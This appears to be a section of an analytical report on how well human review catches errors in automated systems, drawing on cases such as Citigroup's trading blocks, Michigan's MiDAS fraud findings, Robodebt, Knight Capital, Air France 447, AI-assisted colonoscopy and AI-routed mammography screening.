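### Soft and hard blocks

The Citigroup trade allows an unusually direct comparison between soft and hard blocks, although it is only one incident. The trader dismissed every soft block, while the hard blocks stopped $248 billion. Linklaters reads the two notices as requiring hard blocks on the value of a basket, the value of a single-stock order, an order's size relative to normal trading volume, and price.

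Hard blocks have to be loose enough to let legitimate orders through, so they mostly catch extreme errors. After the incident, Citigroup set its London basket limit at $4 billion, which is 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. If the trader had instead typed one extra zero, the $580 million basket would have stayed under the new limit and triggered only the soft block at $100 million.

A limit is also not a hard block if the people it restrains can change it. The PRA found that traders in another part of the business changed a maximum order size 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

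When a hard block stops an order, a person often has to decide what to do next, and can make a new mistake. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move a large shareholding between banks, which required a purchase and a matching sale at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff split the purchase and resubmitted part of it, but did not notice the rejected sale until the market had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

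### Double entry

In the pooled clinical data, double entry produced 14 errors per 10,000 fields, about half the 29 produced by single entry. If the average error costs €100, avoiding those 15 errors saves €1,500, so the second entry is worthwhile if it costs less than 15 cents per field. Double entry is easier to justify for account numbers and loan amounts than for free-text comments.

The pooled error rate for double entry is about one field in 700. If two typists each got 0.29% of fields wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in the same field only about once in 120,000 fields. The gap may exist partly because the single-entry and double-entry rates come from different studies. Both typists may also misread the same bad handwriting, and the person who settles their differences can choose the wrong value. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused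 data mart*, double entry left six errors in 1,100 values, including two wrong patient record numbers.

Reducing errors does not always change the final decision. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, recommends double entry over single entry or visual checking. But correcting the errors had little effect on the trials' conclusions about how well the drug worked.

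People have less to check when two AI models read each document and a person sees only the cases where they disagree. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this method on scanned memory and cognition tests in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*. They report that it raised accuracy from 88% to 97.5%, while people reviewed only about 36% of the pages.

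When people check only the values on which two models disagree, they miss errors that both models make in the same way. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 values from surgical studies. Both models were fully correct for 82% of the values, but for 11% both were wrong or both were only partly right. Nobody would have been asked to check the values for which they gave the same wrong answer.

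### A second approver

A second approver reviews someone else's entry, which is faster than retyping it but less independent. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them almost $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

Citibank staff had to fill in three fields on the payment screen to keep the principal inside the bank, but they filled in only one. One person entered the payment and two others checked and approved it, and all three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but did not give the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank recovered the right to it only after an appeal court ruled in its favour in 2022.

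The two extra people added little protection because they shared the first person's misunderstanding. A better check would have shown them the total leaving the bank, which any of them could have compared with the $7.8 million they expected. For large payments, a bank can also have the approver type the amount and destination account without seeing the first entry, which makes the approval a form of double entry.

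A second approval takes time, but an organisation can require it only for the more dangerous decision, as Allegheny County did for closing high-risk reports. A driverless-car company could let one worker keep a car stopped behind a possible school bus but require two workers to agree before the car drives on. If the workers are usually right, the main drawback would be a few more seconds of waiting.

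## What happened to errors when human review was removed?

Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system in Michigan decided without human review whether unemployed people had committed fraud. The state later reversed 85% of those findings. Australia's Robodebt scheme failed in a similar way. By contrast, a large US car lender made more profitable loans when software replaced its underwriters, and Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

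### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported. People claimed benefits by the week, but the wage data often covered a whole quarter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS therefore spread the quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. If someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost the job, MiDAS would assign $500 to every week. If the person truthfully reported no income for the last seven weeks, they would seem to have hidden $3,500.

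According to the court's 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case brought by five claimants, MiDAS then sent a questionnaire and, by default, found intentional fraud if the person did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the person said the mistake was unintentional. The penalty could reach four times the overpayment. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for payment, and the state could then take the money from tax refunds and wages.

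CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had advised the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency to have examiners review MiDAS's proposed decisions and to average wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. The agency adopted the averaging but let MiDAS issue decisions without an examiner's review.

### What the reversal rates mean

The agency's final results, published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover only penalties that nobody had appealed.

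| Fraud findings | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch decided by computer, reviewed by late 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases the computer started and an investigator then handled, final review | 22,589 | 44% |

The widely quoted 93% reversal rate comes from the first batch, in which the agency confirmed only 1,462 findings, according to Bridge Michigan. If the final 40,195 cases include that whole batch, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. The later cases may have been stronger, or the agency may have changed how it sorted them. In May 2017 it said about 28,000 cases had "some level of staff involvement", but by August it counted only 22,589 handled by an investigator.

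Some people still owed money after a reversal. In most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some people may have won because the evidence was missing.

The gap between 85% and 44% does not isolate the effect of human review, because staff did not receive cases at random. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. Staff-handled cases also involved contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and claimants who replied could explain discrepancies.

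Staff could also have little involvement. In one claimant's file, an employee had opened the cases, but the decisions were marked "batch", the system's own label. They went through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m., yet the agency's witness attributed them to an examiner.

Even when staff decided cases themselves, they used the same decision rules as MiDAS, so they were prone to the same errors. Averaged wages had led to 72% of the reversals in the staff-handled group by May 2017, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

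The state's review found that 44% of the penalties staff had handled were wrong, but this does not show what share of false flags staff caught, because the state reviewed only cases that ended in a penalty. Suppose 85 of every 100 flags that reached staff were false, and staff confirmed all 15 true ones. For 44% of the resulting penalties to be wrong, staff must have dismissed 73 of the false flags, or 86%, and let 12 through. But if only 44 of every 100 flags were false, staff could have produced the same result by approving every flag.

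There is also no comparable error rate from before MiDAS, so the figures cannot show how much automation raised the rate. Automation certainly allowed more accusations, though. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* reports that MiDAS handled more fraud cases in two years than the agency had in either of the previous two decades. Automation removed the limit that slow manual work had placed on how many people a bad rule could affect.

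Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. Carr describes the settlement in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* and reports that some of those accused lost their homes or went bankrupt.

### Robodebt

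Under Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services spread annual income figures from the tax office evenly across the year and compared them with the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they truthfully reported no income.

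Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such mismatches individually and could ask employers for payroll records. The scheme automated the comparison and the debt calculation, and left recipients to explain the difference. If they did not supply the details, the system could use the average. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were five or more years old.

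Officers who reviewed cases had therefore supplied evidence as well as judgement. An officer who obtained the payslips knew when the person had worked, which the annual total could not show. Bringing officers back to approve the averaged debts without payslips would have done little good.

By late 2016 the Robodebt scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Mortgage Business's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

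The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. It called Robodebt "a costly failure of public administration, in both human and economic terms". According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the commission heard evidence from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

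The A$1.73 billion does not measure how much human review would have saved, because some recipients may have owed part of the money and officers would have missed some errors. The averaging rule was also unlawful whether an officer or the automated system applied it.

### Car loans without underwriters

Car lending offers a much better comparison, because the lender in *Rise of the Machines* randomly assigned applications to people or software. In their slides, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships produced roughly 140,000 loans. Loans approved by people earned an average profit of 26.4%. Loans approved by software earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% increase, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower.

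Part of the lender's extra profit came from the software charging interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so borrowers did not necessarily benefit.

The software's advantage was greatest where underwriters had an incentive to get around the lender's rules. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for risky borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for loans, and they approved unusually many risky ones just below that threshold. Automating the decisions removed this incentive as well as the underwriters' judgement. After three years, the default rate in this range was 8 percentage points, or 38%, lower for software-approved loans than for underwriter-approved ones.

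The advantage may not last when conditions change. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) studied about 180,000 loans from Nissan's and Volkswagen's finance companies. It compared borrowers just above and below credit scores at which automatic approval became more common. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human decisions had similar default rates. For loans made after the pandemic began, the estimated three-year default rate for automated decisions rose by 14.3 percentage points relative to the rate for human decisions.

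That estimate is too large to take literally, since only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing a cut-off raised the chance of automated approval by only about 8 percentage points, so the large estimate rests on a small difference. Khoei's broader comparison gives a more plausible figure, with three-year defaults rising by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that also used people, although those lenders may have differed in other ways.

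Human underwriters had responded to the crisis by making smaller and shorter loans. The models needed new repayment data before they could adjust, and the gap narrowed in later years. A lender could therefore gain from automation in normal times and still want underwriters with enough spare capacity to take over when past data no longer predict repayment well. During the pandemic, lenders that used both methods moved only about 2.6% of their loans from software to people, which Khoei attributes partly to a shortage of trained staff.

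### Driving without a driver

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

The company analyzed its own cars, and the result depends on how well its human benchmark matches the roads and conditions in which the cars drive. But the reduction is large enough that modest flaws in the benchmark would not reverse it.

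Waymo has removed the driver, but remote workers still respond to the cars' requests for guidance, as in the school-bus incident in Austin. The crash record therefore reflects the software and the workers together, and cannot show whether the cars would do better or worse without the workers' help.

Injury-crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, unless someone is injured. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo said no collisions or injuries occurred, so these failures would not have changed its injury-crash rate.

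### Why some processes survived the loss of human review

The car lender compared its software with its underwriters on similar applications while both were in use, so it could have found out if the software was worse before relying on it completely. Michigan could have run a much smaller test. With an error rate of 85%, a careful check of 50 findings against weekly wage records would probably have found about 42 that were wrong. Robodebt began as a pilot, but a pilot tests accuracy only if somebody compares the debts with what people actually earned.

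Someone who can change the rule also has to learn about the mistakes. A car lender sees missed payments, though only after a delay, and a company whose car injures someone will usually hear about it. In Michigan, judges were reporting problems by April 2014. One July 2014 decision attributed a false finding to MiDAS's "inability to read fact-finding information", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Some faxed documents went into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read.

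The agency kept the automatic decisions running for more than a year after those warnings. According to the District Court's 2021 opinion, the director ordered the shutdown after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Robodebt likewise continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. People in both organisations recognised the fault, but for a long time they could correct only individual cases.

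Financial incentives may have made the warnings easier to ignore. A bad car loan costs the lender money, whereas a false fraud finding could bring Michigan money. The agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Not all of that growth came from false findings, but a manager who watched only revenue would have considered the system a success.

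An organisation that cannot see its own mistakes depends on the people affected to report them. Michigan had several levels of appeal, from the agency itself up to the state courts, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit explains in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. Many people never appealed because their notices went to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. Those who did appeal joined a queue that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

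About 7% of the fraud cases from the period ended in an appeal (4,955, compared with 62,784 unappealed cases that the state later reviewed). The state reversed about 70% of the unappealed findings, so the low appeal rate is weak evidence that most people accepted the findings.

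## Can a person take over in time when automation fails?

Michigan's computer system issued false fraud findings for almost two years, so people had plenty of time to stop it. But a faulty trading program cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, and Air France Flight 447 fell from cruising altitude into the Atlantic in less than five minutes. People have a good chance of taking over if they have several minutes and a safe way to stop the system, but only an automatic safeguard is fast enough when harm occurs within seconds.

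### Four steps and a deadline

A person who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, decide what to do, and do it. The takeover succeeds only if:

noticing + diagnosing + deciding + acting < time before serious harm

In Citigroup's mistaken trade of 2022, the error went unnoticed for about 11 of the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the order, so a clearer alarm could have saved far more time than a quicker way to cancel.

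Average response times can mislead. Suppose a failure causes harm after 60 seconds and operators take 40 seconds on average. That seems to leave 20 seconds to spare, but if one operator in five needs more than a minute, one takeover in five fails. (Engineers therefore set minimum response times before they count on an operator at all.)

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) matched the response to the speed of the failure. Her examples came mainly from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, it should shut down automatically. If the process can safely run for several minutes while an operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down. Failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,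 they should not build the process. For failures that unfold at speeds between these two, operators can gain time with a few responses they have practised until they no longer need to think about them.

### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make mistakes too, and that they leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and automating the easier work takes away the practice operators need to do them.

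An automatic controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator may notice nothing until the controller can no longer compensate. By then, much of the time available to take over has passed.

Operators take longer to diagnose a problem when they have not been following the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning starts without that knowledge.

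Controlling the process by hand also becomes harder. A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After years of monitoring, a once-skilled operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

Training solves only part of the problem. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and written procedures cannot cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't cover the situation. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge bases her argument on earlier studies and reasoning, and does not estimate how many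 seconds or minutes automation adds to a takeover.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

A Knight program called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In the days before, Knight had installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server could still run Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept count and never retested the function. The new code reused Power Peg's activation signal, so when customers' orders with that signal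 reached the missed server, Power Peg started and kept sending orders.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

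When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. They could not quickly tell where it came from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Staff had noticed the problem early but took much longer to diagnose it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. A missing update had caused the fault, whereas undoing a recent change makes sense when the change itself is the cause. Power Peg was still on those seven servers, and customers' orders now activated it there too.

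By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion.

People made mistakes before and during the incident, but the program was making about 1,500 trades a second, too many for anyone to review individually. Staff could have stopped the fault without understanding it. If a rule had required them to disconnect SMARS whenever an unexplained position passed a set size, they could have acted soon after the market opened and looked for the cause afterwards.

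### Automatic trading limits

An automatic limit is faster still, because it only has to compare a total with a preset maximum. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, before Knight's loss. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, exceed price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule, according to an SEC press release (2013).

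Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the position built up, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in about a second, and a $100 million cap on the whole position would have stopped trading after about 41 seconds. Knight's loss was about 7% of its unwanted position, and the same percentage of $100 million would have been about $7 million.

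Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later that year, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data to generate real quotes. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

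The rule still depends on human judgement, because people choose the limits and the chief executive must certify the controls every year. However, they can do this work before trading starts, without having to decide within minutes. A limit can halt legitimate trading on a busy day, but a short halt will usually cost a broker much less than an uncontrolled loss.

### Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX

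An aircraft cannot stop in midair, so when its automation fails, somebody has to keep flying it. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings temporarily became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The captain had left the cockpit shortly before, so two copilots were in charge.

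After the autopilot disconnected on Air France Flight 447, the pilot at the controls raised the nose to as much as 11 degrees within 10 seconds, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. French investigators thought the shock of the disconnection could explain these excessive inputs. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the disconnection. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall. All 228 people on board died within four and a half minutes of the aircraft leaving its cruising height, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

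The copilots of Air France 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. But the pilot at the controls created a more dangerous problem by acting before anyone had diagnosed the first one. The investigators' list of causes, as quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". Neither copilot had called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about this combination of a difficult task and little practice.

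In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor led a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, reversing the pilots' corrections. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter such a fault within about four seconds. A US congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

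Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the first crew had to diagnose a program they did not know about. The second crew diagnosed the problem well enough to switch off the electric motor that MCAS was using, as Boeing had by then advised, but they were flying too fast to turn the backup wheel by hand.

The day before the first crash, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the motor and landed safely, but did not mention switching it off in their written report to the mechanics. The aircraft took off again the next morning.

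### Why accident files contain few rescues

Investigators study a crash in detail, but a successful rescue often leaves little to investigate. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA study by Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), found that aviation's reporting systems focus on events that reduce safety. Pilots and air traffic controllers rarely report good recoveries because they regard them as part of the job.

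Holbrook and colleagues compare this with a problem from the Second World War. Analysts had mapped the bullet holes on aircraft that returned and planned to add armour where the holes clustered. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that aircraft hit in other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour. Accident files have the opposite gap, because they leave out the flights that somebody saved.

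NASA researchers have tried to show how much is missing. A 2013 report by a US aviation working group found that crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, while other research links human error to up to 80% of accidents. In *Why Didn't They Just Follow the Procedure?*, Barshi (2025) applied both percentages to worldwide jet flights from 2007 to 2016.

| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
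|---|---|---|
| Crew managed a malfunction (safe flights), or human error contributed (accidents) | 48.8 million | 310 |
| Neither | 195.2 million | 78 |

*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from the pilots' union ALPA, calculates from the same figures that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. That overstates what the data show, because many malfunctions would not have caused an accident even if the crew had done nothing, for example when a backup was working. Barshi also gives a ratio of about 629,000 to one, but this counts every safe flight as a human success.

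The calculation is more useful for finding a break-even point. If more than one in 157,000 of those interventions prevented an accident, pilots prevented more accidents than they contributed to. At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, compared with the 310 linked to human error. But an aircraft designed to fly without pilots might handle many of these malfunctions automatically, and it might also fail in new ways. Even a reliable count of the accidents pilots prevented would therefore not show whether removing them makes flying safer.

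Simulators allow more direct measurement because researchers can cause the same failure many times and see how it ends. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* describes one such test, which NASA and the US aviation regulator ran in a Boeing 737-800 simulator because there was little or no data on how many accidents crews prevent.

Holbrook and Null (2023) warn in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* that engineers who design a system to protect it from human mistakes can also remove people's ability to rescue it. A bank's loss database creates a similar risk because it records the trader who caused a loss but usually not the colleague who prevented one. The bank can reduce that risk by logging successful interventions and estimating the loss each one prevented.

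### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Some of the most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

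Detection without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the average number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancerous, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination.

Doctors were not randomly assigned a date to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients were also somewhat younger, and adenomas are much rarer in younger people. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they used only two age groups,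 under 60 and 60 or over. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The 25.3% detection rate in examinations that did use AI is another reason for caution. It was also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, although after adjustment that difference could be due to chance. Either the AI did not fully make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

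Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget a technique practised for decades, and they may have searched less carefully after getting used to the AI's help. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool reliably does one part. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

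A larger study from Norway did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. It measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
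|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement while using AI. The adjusted results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a lasting fall of about 5 percentage points, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. It would also have missed a decline limited to polyps smaller than 5 mm. Ordinary learning during the study could have hidden some loss of skill among the less experienced doctors.

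The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once the AI is gone. Even a temporary decline would matter during a sudden failure, when people have to work without a tool they were using the day before. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though normal learning over that time could have masked an effect.

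In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classifies the Polish result as a signal from a single study that is open to other explanations. Budzyń and colleagues also cite research on airline pilots whose manual flying skills had suffered from heavy use of automation.

Without waiting for this research, an organisation can test whether its own staff can still take over. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. Bainbridge had earlier suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. A lender could switch off its model for one morning a month, without warning its underwriters, and record how long they take to resume processing applications and how many they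 get wrong.

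## Which arrangements of human review work best?

The strongest evidence supports dividing cases between people and machines. A Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women used AI scores to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each breast scan, and radiologists found more cancers while doing 44% less reading. Methods for keeping reviewers alert have weaker support. Asking reviewers for their own judgment before showing them the machine's has had mixed results, and there is better evidence for planting errors to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

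### One radiologist or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to that procedure or to one in which AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

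Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez summarises.

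| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether the new procedure raised the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure therefore passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

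*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to one reader rather than two. At that rate, 100 scans need 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%.

Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening round. Finding them early may still have helped, and Lund University describes most of them as small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also introduced the routing and the marks on the scans together, so it cannot show which of them led to the extra detection.

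A human still read every scan in MASAI. Leaving the low-risk scans unread would save more work, but nobody could then catch a cancer that the AI had scored too low. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* estimated this trade-off from past scans. If radiologists had skipped every scan with a score of 1 to 5, they would have avoided 54% of the examinations and 39% of the false positives, but missed 15 of the 949 cancers they had found. The skipped group also contained 74 of the 305 interval cancers. Both the radiologists and the AI had missed those cancers, so reading the scans again might not have helped much.

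Other trials have divided the work differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists did, and so did the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled this study with MASAI and a Korean one, but advises against using the pooled figure because the three studies addressed different questions. None of them compared routing scans by risk with having AI replace one radiologist, so they do not show which is better.

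### Which cases to automate and which to give to people

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested several arrangements on the same people. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up and earned more for correct answers. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each statement was true.

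Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements people classify correctly when they see x. An organisation that follows the AI is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It should automate the case if that probability exceeds V(x), and otherwise give it to a person. The rule works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% are true.

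The researchers estimated V(x) from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probability in view | 74.9% |
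| AI decides the confident cases, and people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| People decide every case and see the exact probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. Having people decide only the cases where the AI was uncertain raised the score by 1.6 percentage points, while having them decide every case with the AI's help did not improve on the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference, because a probability near 50% gives them little information.

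People did badly on the cases where the AI was confident, mainly because they trusted their own research too much. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, whereas getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would have added only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided.

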